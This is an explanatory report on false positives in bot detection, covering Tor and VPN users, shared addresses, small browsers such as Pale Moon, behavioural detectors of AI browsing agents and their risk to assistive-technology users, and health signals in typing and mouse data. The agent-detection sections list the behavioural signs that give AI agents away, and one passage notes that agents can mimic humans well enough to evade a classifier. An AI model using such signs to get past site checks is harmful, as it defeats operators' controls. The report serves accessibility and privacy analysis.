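Programs made all of these requests, so some sites may have reacted to the automation as well as to Tor. Comparing the Tor requests with direct requests from similar programs removes much of that effect, but it can't show how a site would treat a person using Tor's browser. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) reviewed 81 papers that used automated browsers to study the web and found that 83% did not discuss whether bot detection had blocked those browsers.

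### What newer measurements cover

Firefox counts how often its users encounter five kinds of CAPTCHA and whether they pass them. Mozilla's *Firefox’s CAPTCHA Detection* gives results for people using ordinary windows and standard privacy settings. Turnstile passed 98.7% of the checks that reached a result. With reCAPTCHA v2, 59.5% of completed checks needed only a click on the checkbox, and the rest required a picture puzzle.

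The remaining 1.3% of Turnstile checks failed, which gives a useful but rough false positive rate for an ordinary Firefox user. Some of the failures may have come from bots running Firefox, and the count leaves out people who gave up before the check finished. It also leaves out anyone who has switched off Firefox's usage reports, which privacy-minded people are probably more likely to do. A Turnstile check reached a result on 2.1% of page loads, so about one page load in 3,700 ended in a failed check.

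DataDome shows its puzzle only to visitors it already distrusts. While building the counter, Mozilla's developer could trigger the puzzle reliably only with a Tor connection and Firefox's fingerprint resistance switched on. Users completed 48.3% of the puzzles they saw, and DataDome then blocked as many as 66.5% of those who had finished, though the true share may be lower because reloading a blocked page counts as another block. DataDome blocked only about six page loads in a million, which is negligible for Firefox users as a whole, but the few people who looked suspicious had a good chance of being refused even after solving the puzzle.

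Firefox also records whether someone uses strict privacy settings or a private window. Mozilla could therefore compare these users' failure rates with everyone else's, but its documentation lists both comparisons as open questions.

The evidence is better for people who share an address without choosing to. Only about 4.3 billion internet addresses of the older type are possible, so many internet providers put hundreds or thousands of customers behind a single address. North America and Europe received most of the early addresses, and sharing is now especially common in Africa and parts of Asia. Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users* (2025), studied how Cloudflare's systems and customers treat these shared addresses.

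Cloudflare's bot scores did not put people who share IP addresses at a disadvantage. The median share of requests that looked automated was 4.8% for shared addresses and 4.7% for others, and the mean was lower for shared addresses, at 7% against 13.1%. But Cloudflare's customers limited the number of requests from shared addresses three times as often, presumably because their rules counted requests per address. That threefold difference is per address, not per person. One limit on a shared address can slow down hundreds of people, so the difference per person is probably much greater.

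A fairly practical remedy for this type of false positive is to identify shared addresses and either set a higher request limit for them or count requests per browser instead. Giotsas and Fayed trained a classifier to recognise addresses shared by a provider's customers, and it labelled 98% of the test addresses correctly.

They gave no comparable figures for VPN users. Mozilla says that sites routinely block VPN users, some on purpose and others because they limit requests per address, but it doesn't estimate how many. Sites may be less willing to raise the limit for a VPN, since a bot operator can subscribe to one as easily as anyone else.

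### Pale Moon and other small browsers

Pale Moon is a small independent browser with its own page-rendering engine. At the end of January 2025, its users began to fail Cloudflare's checks on many websites, and the check's script sometimes made the browser hang. Hale, in *Cloudflare admits security tool is blocking some challenger browsers* (2025), reported that the checks also blocked Falkon, SeaMonkey and an older extended-support version of Firefox. BenFenner, in *Cloudflare Accused of Blocking Niche Browsers* (2025), wrote that similar episodes in March and July 2024 had ended within about a week, but this one had already lasted more than six weeks.

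Michael Tremante of Cloudflare, posting on Pale Moon's forum as mstremante (2025) in *CloudFlare discussion thread*, replied that Cloudflare had no code aimed at the major browsers and relied on well-known web standards. By Cloudflare's account, Pale Moon lacked two functions that the check expected, one that draws text and one that converts the measurements of a rectangle on the page into a standard data format. Pale Moon also handled content security policies, which limit the scripts a page may run, differently from other browsers. Tremante added that Cloudflare issues no challenges by default and that site owners switch them on, usually because they have a problem with bots.

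Pale Moon's founder, who posts as Moonchild, disputed much of this. Pale Moon did have the text-drawing function, but Cloudflare apparently expected it to be ready at a particular moment. When volunteers made a supported browser identify itself as Pale Moon, Cloudflare promptly blocked it. Moonchild took this as proof that the check looked at more than browser functions. That seems right, but it doesn't prove bias against Pale Moon, because a bot detector would look for any browser whose stated name contradicts its fingerprint.

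Tremante offered to drop the security policy test for Pale Moon temporarily if its developers committed to a date for adding the missing features. Moonchild replied that nobody could honestly promise a date so early, and that Cloudflare should let legitimate users through in the meantime. Tremante worried that bot developers would exploit the exception. A browser's name is just text it sends with each request, so any bot can claim to be Pale Moon. Identifying Pale Moon by its actual features would be safer, but Cloudflare would first have to test the browser properly.

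Pale Moon's developers eventually changed the browser. *CloudFlare*, a status thread on the same forum, reports that development versions passed a Cloudflare test page that had no exception for Pale Moon, and that the developers planned to release the changes in July 2025. Other small browsers took longer. In Mottola's *cross-site issue* (2025), a discussion among SeaMonkey users, one user wrote on 24 July that the problem still seemed unsolved.

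Cloudflare opened a programme for browser developers that August. In *Announcing the Cloudflare Browser Developer Program* (2025), Lee and Payne acknowledge that legitimate browsers can fail the checks, and that strict tests risk shutting out people on less common platforms while looser ones make abuse easier. Developers who join can report faults and may have their browser added to Cloudflare's automated tests. This could catch problems before they reach users, but only in browsers whose developers have time to take part.

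According to Lee and Payne, Chrome, Safari, Firefox, Opera and Edge account for 94% of the browsers that encounter Cloudflare's checks. The other 6% include more than 100 browsers, some of them built into games consoles, classroom displays and social media apps. In 2025, Cloudflare's *Supported browsers* offered only "best-effort" support for browsers not on its list. It also warned of occasional problems with heavily modified browsers and with any browser or operating system more than five years old. Some people use older software because they can't afford a newer device. The August 2026 version still warns that fingerprint protection and VPN extensions can interfere with the checks. Cloudflare advises people to disable their extensions and reload the page, which may put those who rely on them for safety at risk.

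### What operators gain

Operators have good reasons to use this evidence. Attackers hide behind shared addresses, and a site that ignored an address's record would let some of them in. An invisible check also takes much less time than a puzzle. When Cloudflare introduced Turnstile in 2022, it said it had cut the average time visitors spent on a challenge from 32 seconds to one, according to Technology Decisions' *Cloudflare releases alternative to CAPTCHAs*. That saves 1,000 visitors about eight and a half hours in total. At the failure rate in Mozilla's data, about 13 of the 1,000 checks would fail, and a few visitors may lose access to the site.

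Bacevicius, Foppa and Elmore report in *The most-seen UI on the Internet?* (2026) that Cloudflare served 2.14 billion Turnstile checks and challenge pages a day in 2023 and 7.67 billion by early 2026, an increase they attribute to a rise in bot attacks. Their team redesigned the error messages after testing them on eight people in eight countries. Participants had taken red warnings to mean that they had failed for good, even when a retry would have worked. The new messages name the fault, such as a wrong clock on the device, and link to instructions for fixing it. These instructions don't help people who are flagged only because they use an unusual browser.

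The benefit to operators also depends on how many bots the checks catch. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* tested five detectors on bots filling in forms such as a product review. The detectors were reCAPTCHA v3, Turnstile, hCaptcha's passive mode, FingerprintJS Pro and Roundtable's own product, Proof of Human. Each bot attempted each task ten times, and detection rates ranged from 33% to 87%.

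Those rates depend partly on what Roundtable counted as a detection for each product, and Roundtable has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells one of the five. In a separate test, it found that reCAPTCHA v3 did not detect Operator, OpenAI's AI browsing agent.

The benchmark's test visitors were all programs, so its detection rates don't measure how often people are wrongly flagged. Roundtable's *Invisible, continuous verification* reports that Roundtable's own product wrongly flagged 0.2% of legitimate users in a separate set of test data. The rate for Tor users could be much higher.

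Tests that examine the browser are a poor way to catch an AI agent that uses ordinary Chrome, because the browser is genuine. Making these tests stricter would do little to stop such an agent but could easily block more people with unusual browsers.

*FP-Inconsistent* recommends showing a CAPTCHA instead of blocking outright, to help people whom an invisible check wrongly flags as bots. Many sighted Tor users could then get through, but blind Tor users would face the audio puzzles that blind people often fail.

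## Detectors of AI browsing agents and users of assistive technology

An AI browsing agent can run in an ordinary copy of Chrome, so some researchers try to detect it from how the visitor types, scrolls and clicks. Two studies from 2026 describe detectors that separated agents from people with almost no errors. Neither study reports testing anyone who used assistive technology. Yet some of the signs that distinguished the agents, such as a click with no pointer movement before it, also appear when people use a screen reader or only a keyboard. No published study appears to have measured how often these detectors flag such people, so the risk to them is an inference, though a fairly strong one for people who never use a mouse.

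### Seven agents and 56 students

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) compared human visitors with seven agents on a website they built for the study. The five commercial agents were OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and Meta's Manus. The other two, Browser Use and Skyvern, are open source. Each agent made 1,000 visits, split among three tasks: booking a flight through a long form, finding three keyboards under $50 in a shop, and reading a forum thread and posting a summary. The human visitors were 56 undergraduates, who did each task three times on their own computers for extra course credit. That should have produced 504 human sessions, but the paper reports 546 and does not explain the difference.

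A script on the site recorded 418 browser fingerprint features and 50 behavioural features. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on 80% of the sessions and tested it on the rest. The classifier had to assign every session to one of eight classes, one for each agent and one for people.

They measured its performance with the F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall. Precision is the share of sessions assigned to a class that belong to it, and recall is the share of a class's sessions that the classifier assigns to it. A score of 1 means no errors.

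| Evidence used | F1 on tasks included in training | F1 on a task left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Browser fingerprint | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Behaviour | 0.9994 | 0.63–0.80 |
| Both | 1.0000 | 0.93–0.97 |

Fingerprints did worst because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude often had identical ones when they ran on the same computer. The classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly by behaviour, but only on tasks it had been trained on. When the researchers trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 score using behaviour alone fell to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for the shop and 0.63 for the flight booking. A site that installs a ready-made detector will usually have pages unlike those in the training data, so these lower scores probably better predict how it would perform there.

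F1 falls when the classifier mistakes a student for Comet, which is a false positive, but also when it mistakes Comet for Atlas. The paper does not separate these errors for the unfamiliar tasks, so the lower scores don't show how many students the classifier flagged.

Adding the browser fingerprint brought the scores back above 0.93, but the classifier may have recognised the students' laptops, which would not help with a new visitor. The students used their own computers, and each student's laptop also appeared in the training data through the other two tasks. The agents ran on the researchers' machines or on their makers' servers, and no student's fingerprint matched an agent's. Wang and colleagues warn that people and agents could well share fingerprints in practice. This would happen, for example, if someone ran an agent in the browser she normally uses.

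The classifier needed about three minutes of activity to reach its best score using behaviour alone, and about one minute using both kinds of evidence. Many visits are shorter than that. A site operator who wants to stop an agent before it submits a form has to decide on less evidence.

### What distinguished the agents from the students

Typing produced some of the clearest differences. The classifier's most important feature was whether anything had been pasted. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet paste their text into a form, while Claude normally changes a field's contents directly, without keystrokes. In the forum task, the researchers told all the agents to type rather than paste, and only Claude changed its method.

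Browser Use, Skyvern and Manus press keys with average gaps of 5.3, 9.5 and 1.4 milliseconds, respectively. The students averaged 120 milliseconds, varied their timing far more, and often pressed the next key before releasing the last. Corrections were a poor way to tell agents from students, because Manus and Skyvern pressed the delete key about as often as the students did. Manus seems to use it to clear a field before filling it, and Skyvern repeatedly typed an answer, deleted it and typed a similar one.

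The agents' pointer movements were just as revealing. A moving mouse sends the page a continuous stream of position reports. Before each click, the agents sent only one report, at the target itself, immediately followed by the button press and release, so the pointer seemed to jump from one button to the next. These jumps left no path whose curvature could be measured, and path curvature was the second most important feature in the classifier.

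Some agents also scrolled by jumping instantly to a particular element, stopping at the same positions across visits, while others scrolled down in short bursts. The students generally scrolled for longer and less regularly, although ChatGPT Agent's scrolls were longer than theirs on average.

*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) also found that agents generally use keyboard controls rather than moving the mouse. It describes Skyvern as an exception that behaves much like a person, but Wang and colleagues saw no continuous pointer movement from any of their seven agents, including Skyvern. The signs evidently depend on an agent's version and set-up. Many people with tremor, paralysis or no sight also rely on the keyboard to use the web, so a detector that treats heavy keyboard use as a sign of an agent could wrongly flag them.

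### People who solved CAPTCHAs with a mouse

The second detector had a larger but narrower human sample. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) took its human data from a public collection of more than 14,000 sessions in which people solved visual CAPTCHAs with a mouse. Nobody in these sessions typed or scrolled. The agent data consisted of 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome through Playwright, a widely used program for controlling browsers, on tasks such as logging in, filling in forms and reading Wikipedia. The researchers simulated the ordinary bots.

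The researchers first trained four detectors on people and bots only, then tested them on AI agent sessions. The detectors classified 39.1%, 34.5%, 30.0% and 0% of the agent sessions as human. When the researchers retrained with a separate class for agents, three types of model each identified every agent in all ten runs.

Choudhary and colleagues' detector still caught every agent after they removed every measure of the pauses between actions. They had expected agents to stand out by their rhythm, since an agent pauses while the language model decides what to do and then acts in a burst. Detection instead depended largely on missing signals. Playwright sends neither the stream of small movements that a hand on a mouse produces nor any scroll wheel signals. For measurements that a session might lack, the classifier also received a marker showing whether the measurement existed, so it could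 learn directly from missing measurements. The researchers say the detector recognises automation software, not an agent's reasoning. This is worrying for disabled people because much assistive technology also sends commands to the browser for its user.

The agents typed and scrolled and the people did not, so the researchers saw a risk that a classifier might simply learn to label anyone who types as an agent. They removed the features connected with typing, scrolling and pauses, and the classifier still found every agent. This addresses the difference in tasks but not the selection of people, because all nine remaining measurements describe the pointer, the clicks or the timing of events, and everybody in the human data had used a mouse, which excluded people who can't.

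The three models labelled between 0.7% and 1.5% of human sessions as bots, even though the people in them used a mouse. The paper also recommends a simpler detector that uses only two measurements, the rate of pointer movements and the variation in how long clicks last. This detector identified every agent and labelled no people or bots as agents, but its F1 score averaged over the three classes was 0.904. Since its score for agents was perfect, its scores for people and bots must average about 0.86, which means it mistook a person for a bot or a bot for a person in roughly one in seven of those sessions.

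The search for small sets of measurements also found one measurement that, used alone, detected 100% of agents, but only because it labelled every visitor an agent, including all the people. Choudhary and colleagues warn that the detection rate can mislead anyone who looks at nothing else, which is a good reason to distrust an advertisement that gives no other figure.

### What assistive technology sends to a page

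A browser reports input to a page as a series of events. Moving a mouse and clicking a button normally produces many movement events, then a press, a release and a click. By design, the click does not require a mouse. An older wording of the web standard, quoted in a mailing-list message from Kacmarcik, required browsers to simulate a left click whenever someone activated a button or link, "regardless of the actual device used". Zbarsky (2026), in *Activation behavior and click interaction is not specified*, notes that the current draft still requires the click but leaves its details undefined, so browsers may differ. W3C's *Pointer Events* (2021) advises developers to rely on general events such as clicks so that pages work with every kind of input.

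A person who moves to a button with the Tab key and presses Enter produces a click without any pointer movement, as the standards intend. The page works, but a detector that expects pointer movement before each click has none to measure.

Screen readers complicate this further. *JavaScript touch/pointer events research notes*, from the accessibility consultancy TPGi, reports that several combinations of browser and screen reader sent "faked" mouse presses and releases along with the click. Chrome did so with the Windows screen readers JAWS and NVDA. With Apple's VoiceOver on a Mac, pressing Space or Enter sent only a click, while the key combination that VoiceOver suggests also sent the simulated press and release. Lauke (2014) had compiled these results by April of that year, and current versions may behave differently.

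According to a 2020 report in WebKit Bugzilla, the bug tracker for Safari's engine, activating a button with VoiceOver sent the page a mouse press, a release and a click, but not the newer "pointer" events that accompany them when someone uses a real mouse. A detector that looks for inconsistencies could easily mistake this incomplete sequence for a forgery.

This evidence suggests that some screen reader users resemble AI agents more closely than other keyboard users do. All seven agents in the FP-Agent study sent a mouse press with almost no movement before it, and a screen reader's simulated press looks similar. Someone who only presses Enter sends no mouse press.

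Some blind people do move the pointer, however. *Unintended Privacy Risks of Using Assistive Technology on Web Applications* (Amjad, Jah and Gulzar, 2026) describes how screen reader users can explore a page either by pressing Tab repeatedly or by moving the mouse and listening to whatever is under it. The second method produces pointer movement, probably long and wandering. The researchers simulated both methods with software, so their study can't show how many blind people use each or how a detector would score the movement.

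There is less evidence about other tools. The table compares the signs of an agent with what each way of browsing is likely to send. The entries for keyboards and screen readers draw on the standards and tests above. The other entries are inferences from how such software usually works, and individual products differ.

| How the person uses the page | What the page probably receives | Similar sign in agents |
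|---|---|---|
| Keyboard only | Clicks without pointer movement, and scrolling without a wheel | Missing mouse and wheel events |
| Screen reader | Clicks, sometimes with a simulated mouse press, and jumps to the next heading or link | Clicks without a trail, instant scrolling |
| Dictation | Whole words or phrases at once, or very fast simulated keystrokes | Inserted text, tiny gaps between keys |
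| Switch | Clicks that scanning software generates when the user presses the switch | Clicks without a trail |
| Eye tracker | A pointer that jumps with the gaze, then a click of fixed length | Jumping pointer, uniform clicks |
| Password manager | A complete name and password with little or no typing | Inserted text |

Switch users often use scanning software, which highlights the items on a page one after another until the user presses the switch to choose one. The user may wait a long time between choices and then produce a click identical to the last. With an eye tracker, how the pointer moves depends on the software and its settings. Some programs move the pointer continuously with the eyes, while others place it on the target only once the user has looked there long enough.

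Scrolling also varies among people who don't use assistive technology. Someone who presses Page Down or drags the scroll bar produces no wheel events. People who turn off animation because it makes them dizzy may see the page move in jumps, as it does for an agent.

A person who shares some signs with AI agents won't necessarily be flagged, because a classifier weighs many features together. Someone who types slowly with one finger leaves long, uneven gaps between keys. On that measure, they differ from the agents even more than the students did, which might outweigh the missing pointer movement. The people most at risk are presumably those who show several of the signs at once. For example, someone who dictates all their text and selects links by voice may send a page neither ordinary keystrokes nor a pointer trail.

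Detectors can accommodate a different way of clicking if enough people use it, as touchscreens suggest. According to web.dev's *Touch and mouse*, an ordinary tap sends touch events, followed by one mouse movement, a press, a release and a click. Without the touch events, that would look much like a click by one of the seven agents. A detector that flagged everyone with a phone would be unusable, so its developers have a strong reason to check for touch first. Password managers are common enough to get the same attention, but developers could overlook switches and eye trackers for years because few people use them.

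### What an error-free test can show

The FP-Agent classifier that used both kinds of evidence made no errors in its test, which included about 109 human sessions (20% of 546). If the true false positive rate is *p* and the sessions are independent, the chance of no false positives in 109 sessions is (1 − *p*)^109. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 2.7%, so the test is compatible with a false positive rate that high. At that rate, a site with 500,000 human visits would wrongly flag about 14,000 of them.

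The sessions were probably not independent, because each student contributed several. A classifier that accepts a student's first flight booking will most likely accept the second. Statisticians allow for this by replacing the number of sessions *n* with a smaller effective number, *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *m* is the average number of sessions per person and *r* is the correlation between results for the same person. The test contained about two sessions per student. With a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about 74 instead of 109, and the upper limit rises to roughly 4%. If all of a student's sessions have the same result, the effective number falls to 56, one for each student, and the limit is above 5%.

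The paper does not report whether the researchers kept all of each student's sessions in either the training set or the test set. If they split the sessions at random, nearly every student in the test set was also in the training set, so the test measures how well the classifier works on students whose sessions it was trained on. Its error rate for new people could be higher than any of these limits, and cannot be calculated from the published scores.

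The sample is even less informative about disabled people. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that undergraduates represent a narrow part of the population, but argue that the data are sufficient to show that people and agents behave differently. That is reasonable for their purpose, which was to find out whether detection is possible, but the data don't support a false positive rate for the public. If 2% of students used assistive technology, a random group of 56 would include none about a third of the time, and only one or two in most other cases. Even if the sample included a switch user, with a random split the classifier would probably have trained on some of that person's sessions and then passed the rest as human, so a perfect score could still hide a serious problem.

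Choudhary and colleagues give a confidence interval for how often their detector catches agents, which doesn't measure how often it wrongly flags people. The detector caught all of the agent sessions in each run, but there were only about 154, so the true detection rate could be as low as 97.6%. They also report a much narrower interval based on 22,990 predictions, which counts every session ten times, once per run. Testing a session again with a retrained model provides some information about the model, but it doesn't add another visitor to the sample.

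Their experiment with the four simpler detectors is more informative about untested groups, although the researchers designed it for another purpose. All four detectors had trained on the same people and bots but on no agents, and the share of agents they accepted as human ranged from 0% to 39.1%. Switch users are also missing from the training data, so no one can predict from a detector's published accuracy whether it would accept nearly all of them or almost none.

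### Adobe's mouse-movement test

Adobe's websiteBot, a plug-in for its visitor-statistics software, has used a much simpler check of this kind for years. In a 2021 post on Adobe's customer forum, *WebsiteBot Plug-in and Flagging Users with Accessibility Challenges*, catherine_kumseun wrote that the plug-in waits for the mouse to move and treats a desktop visitor whose mouse stays still as a likely bot. She asked whether it might flag people who navigate by keyboard. Within a week, an Adobe employee called this "a valid concern" and promised that the company would add a way to account for keyboard use.

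The promise may not have solved the problem. In February 2023, another forum post, *WebsiteBot Plugin* (2023), reported that a customer's own tests had found the plug-in still treating people who used accessibility features as bots. The post doesn't name the features or give numbers from which to calculate a false positive rate. It is still the closest thing to a direct test of the overlap, and its result is what the technical evidence would suggest.

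The customer in that case planned to conceal visitors' internet addresses in its records, except for suspected bots. People who used accessibility features would have lost this privacy protection, rather than access to a page, and would have had no way to notice.

### Catching agents without flagging these people

Site operators have a reason to want behavioural detectors, because blocking that relies on agents identifying themselves will mostly stop the agents that do. When Wang and colleagues switched on the AI-blocking controls in Cloudflare's free service, the service stopped only Manus, and the other six agents finished their tasks. Manus was probably stopped because it is on Cloudflare's list of bots that identify themselves.

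It is unclear how long behavioural detection will keep its advantage. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) found that agents can imitate human behaviour well enough for the FP-Agent behavioural classifier to classify them as human. If determined operators can disguise their agents, a stricter rule about pointer movement will mainly catch undisguised agents and people who cannot change how they use a computer.

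Detectors could reduce the harm by looking for signs of automation and giving less weight to the absence of signs of human behavior. ChatGPT Agent sometimes claimed to be running on a Mac but pasted text with the Windows shortcut, a combination few people would produce. Claude's keystrokes were less than a millisecond apart, but dictation software that enters text as simulated keystrokes might be just as fast, so this sign could also flag people who use it. Each sign would need testing with the tools that disabled people use.

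A detector could also treat missing pointer data as a lack of evidence, as Xu and Li's scoring scheme does for visits it cannot classify. The site would then need other evidence, such as the account's age or an email confirmation. This would let some agents through, particularly on pages without accounts, but a site could save its strictest checks for payments or bulk purchases. Wang and colleagues mention that a site could show agents a different version of a page instead of blocking them. This would be much better than being blocked for a person wrongly labelled as an agent, provided that version worked with their screen reader.

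The most direct remedy is to record people who use screen readers, switches, dictation and eye trackers, add their sessions to the training data, and test the detector on other people who use the same tools. The results would need to include a separate false positive rate for each group. This would probably work fairly well for common tools, but it creates a privacy risk. The detector would have to recognise switch users in order to accept them, and the same recordings of typing and pointer movement can reveal a good deal about a visitor's health.

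## What typing and mouse movement reveal about illness and age

Behavioural checks spare visitors a puzzle by analysing how they type and move a mouse, which depends on their nerves and muscles. Medical researchers use the same kind of data to look for Parkinson's disease, tremor and other conditions. An illness that changes these movements might make a person more likely to be wrongly flagged as a bot, and a company that records the movements to find bots may be collecting health information.

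### The basic measures

Hold time is the interval between pressing a key and releasing it, typically about 100 milliseconds. Flight time is the interval between releasing one key and pressing the next. Software can measure both without knowing which key the person pressed. It can also calculate the pointer's path, speed and acceleration from the mouse's position reports. Tremor shows up as small back-and-forth movements.

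The speed of a mouse movement is hard to interpret without knowing the target's size and distance. *Mouse Dynamics Behavioral Biometrics* (Khan, Devlen and colleagues, 2022) describes Fitts's law as one of the foundations of the field. The law gives the difficulty of a pointing movement as log₂(2*A*/*W*), where *A* is the distance to the target and *W* is its width. A button 32 pixels wide and 512 pixels away has a difficulty of 5, and doubling its width lowers the difficulty to 4. Harder movements take longer, so a movement may be slow only because the button was small.

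Typing and mouse habits differ enough between people to help identify them. In the nineteenth century, telegraph dispatchers could recognise operators by the rhythm of their keying.

### Parkinson's disease in ordinary typing

Parkinson's disease makes movement slower and less regular. *Computer keyboard interaction as an indicator of early Parkinson's disease* (Giancardo, Sánchez-Ferro and colleagues, 2016) tested whether the disease could be detected solely from how long people held down each key. In Madrid, 42 people with early Parkinson's and 43 without it copied a folk tale on a laptop for about 14 minutes. Software split the typing into 90-second windows, scored the pattern of hold times in each, and averaged the scores to get the neuroQWERTY index. The researchers trained the software on one group and tested it on another, then swapped the groups.

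The index had an AUC of 0.81, meaning that a randomly chosen patient had an 81% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen person without the disease. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. At one threshold, the index identified 71% of patients and mislabelled 16% of people without the disease. Single 90-second windows gave an AUC of 0.79, and filling in a long web form can easily take that long.

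The study excluded people with limited use of their arms, cognitive impairment or sleep disorders, so it can't show whether the index would confuse Parkinson's with, say, arthritis. Patients who took levodopa, a common Parkinson's drug, had gone without it for 18 hours, which probably made the signs clearer.

Arroyo-Gallego, Ledesma-Carbayo and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Motor Impairment in Early Parkinson’s Disease via Natural Typing Interaction*, then tested the clinic-trained software on about a week of home typing by 25 patients and 27 other people, and it achieved an AUC of 0.76. Their program stored only the timing and general type of each key, not what people typed. A company that promises not to record visitors' words could therefore still hold timing data that may show signs of the disease.

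Results from Tappy, another set of home recordings, have been much less consistent. *High-accuracy detection of early Parkinson's Disease using multiple characteristics of finger movement* (Adams, 2017) reported an AUC of 0.98 from typing recorded throughout the day, but only 53 of 103 participants had typed enough to be included. *Cross-dataset Multivariate Time-series Model for Parkinson’s Diagnosis via Keyboard Dynamics* (Francesconi, Cappetta and colleagues, 2025) reported far worse results on Tappy with eight kinds of neural network. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable and Reliable Keystroke Biomarkers in Parkinson's Disease* (Bondade, 2026) found that simpler methods did no better than chance on it.

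| Study | People with and without Parkinson's | Typing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giancardo and colleagues | 42 and 43 | Copying a text in a clinic | 0.81 |
| Bondade | 42 and 43 | The same recordings | 0.75 |
| Arroyo-Gallego and colleagues | 25 and 27 | Everyday typing at home | 0.76 |
| Adams | 53 in total | Everyday typing (Tappy) | 0.98 |
| Francesconi and colleagues | 57 and 46 | Everyday typing (Tappy) | 0.46–0.71 |
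| Bondade | 40 and 40 | Everyday typing (Tappy) | 0.38–0.46 |
| Francesconi and colleagues | 18 and 15 | Set phrases on a phone in a clinic | 0.73–0.91 |

The 0.91 in the last row is the best result from eight models on only 33 people, so it is probably too high. Alfalahi, Khandoker and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic accuracy of keystroke dynamics as digital biomarkers for fine motor decline*, pooled earlier research and estimated that typing tests identify 86% of people with Parkinson's and wrongly flag 17% of people without it. But results varied between studies far more than chance would explain. The evidence that early Parkinson's shows in typing is fairly good for controlled tests and mixed for everyday typing.

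Even the better home result is weak evidence of whether any one person has Parkinson's. About 1% of people over 60 have the disease. At the threshold that Arroyo-Gallego and colleagues report, the software identified 73% of patients and wrongly labelled 31% of other people as having it. Among 100,000 people over 60, it would correctly label 730 and wrongly label about 30,700, so only about 2% of those labelled would have Parkinson's. The wrong labels could harm people if, for example, an insurer obtained them.

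### Pointer movements and tremor

White, Doraiswamy and Horvitz (2018), in *Detecting neurodegenerative disorders from web search signals*, analysed 18 months of Bing logs from 31.3 million people who had searched for symptoms of Parkinson's. The researchers had no medical records, so they took searches like "just diagnosed with parkinsons", which 703 people had typed, as evidence of the disease. Their classifier combined search queries with pointer movements and scrolling. When they set it to mislabel 1% of the other searchers, it found 42% of the 703. It therefore labelled about 295 people correctly and about 313,000 wrongly, although a few of the latter may have had the disease without saying so.

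Repeated searches were the most informative sign, followed by the number and frequency of tremor-like pointer movements. An ordinary website would not have data on those searches. The AUC rose from 0.82 with six months of data to 0.94 with eighteen, so the privacy risk depends partly on how long a company keeps one person's records together.

A later study, *Population-scale hand tremor analysis via anonymized mouse cursor signals* (White and Horvitz, 2019), asked 1,000 people to click on targets and say whether their hands shook. Pointer movements showed tremor in 49 of the 67 people who reported it (73%) and in 32 of the 933 others (3.4%). During 17 days of ordinary searching, 14% of 19 million Bing users made at least one tremor-like movement. Essential tremor, the most common kind, affects an estimated 0.4% to 5.6% of people, so many of these movements presumably had other causes, such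 as tiredness.

A purpose-built test can be more accurate. In *Computer mouse use captures ataxia and parkinsonism, enabling accurate measurement and detection* (2019), Gajos, Reinecke and colleagues had people click on targets for a few minutes. Their software identified 42 of 46 people with parkinsonism (Parkinson's and similar disorders) and mislabelled none of 29 healthy people. It also identified 12 of 16 people with ataxia (a loss of coordination) whose dominant arm had seemed normal to a clinician. But the people with parkinsonism were 66 years old on average, while the healthy people were 26. The researchers adjusted for age but warn that the remaining differences may have inflated the accuracy.

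### Age, tiredness and other conditions

For their age adjustment, Gajos and colleagues collected results from 229,017 online volunteers aged 5 to 85. Speed and smoothness were best in the late teens, but movement errors generally declined throughout adulthood. An older person's pointer may therefore be slower but more accurate than a student's. In the Bing data, people over 50 had more tremor-like movements, but age group explained only about 0.4% of the variation between searchers. Bing estimated those ages with software that was right about 80% of the time, so any real difference would look smaller.

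Being half asleep also changes typing. In an earlier experiment that Giancardo and colleagues describe, software distinguished the normal typing of 14 healthy people from their typing just after they were woken abruptly, with an AUC above 0.9. Ordinary tiredness at the end of a working day may have a much smaller effect. Dimaratos and Pöhn (2024), in *Evaluation Scheme to Analyze Keystroke Dynamics Methods*, also list stress, depression and alcohol as influences on typing.

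The evidence on other illnesses varies. *Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis* (2025) reports that most measures of phone typing timing differed between 102 people with multiple sclerosis and 24 without it. The studies reviewed in *Online Behavioral Digital Phenotyping for Depression* (2026) link some symptoms of depression to longer gaps between keys and others to shorter ones.

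### From unusual movement to a wrong flag

These studies measured how illness changes typing and pointer movement. None ran a bot detector, so the link between unusual movement and a wrong flag is an inference.

The risk depends on how the detector works. The AI agents in the tests described earlier typed very fast and regularly, so a detector trained to separate people from such agents might rate the uneven typing of someone with Parkinson's as especially human. But other signs could count against that person. Gajos and colleagues found that both patient groups had longer clicks and paused more often and for longer, and agents also pause between actions.

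A detector that learns typical behavior and flags anyone far from the average is more worrying. The neuroQWERTY result, an AUC of 0.81, gives a rough idea of the possible effect. If the scores of people with and without Parkinson's follow bell curves of equal width, that AUC puts the two averages about 1.24 standard deviations apart. A detector that used this score and flagged the most extreme 1% of people without Parkinson's would flag about 14% of those with it. With the AUC of 0.76 from home typing, it would flag about 9%. These figures illustrate the mechanism and don't estimate any product's false positive rate, because a real bot detector would use many other measurements and would not be designed to find Parkinson's.

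A site might flag shaky pointer movements to catch bots that add artificial jitter. If its rule responded to the same movements as White and Horvitz's software, it would flag 73% of people with hand tremor and 3.4% of everyone else.

Someone flagged for this reason would probably be flagged again. Bondade compared recordings of people typing at two clinic visits and found that about 90% of the variation in a measure of how strongly each person favoured slow keystrokes came from lasting differences between people.

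Correcting the detector can create a privacy problem. Gajos and colleagues adjusted for age by comparing each person's result with the average for their age, which requires knowing how old they are. To do the same for tremor, a site would have to ask visitors whether they have one or infer it from their movements. A trained classifier may have no explicit category for tremor, but if it makes allowances for shaky pointer movements, some part of its calculation has to respond to them. Whoever runs it could probably extract that information.

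### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to compare people with their own past behaviour. Some login systems already do this by storing a profile of each user's typing and updating it as the typing changes. Someone who has always typed slowly then looks normal. But the site has to recognise returning visitors and keep a profile of each, and it has nothing to compare a new visitor with. If a user has a progressive disease, the updates could also record its progress.

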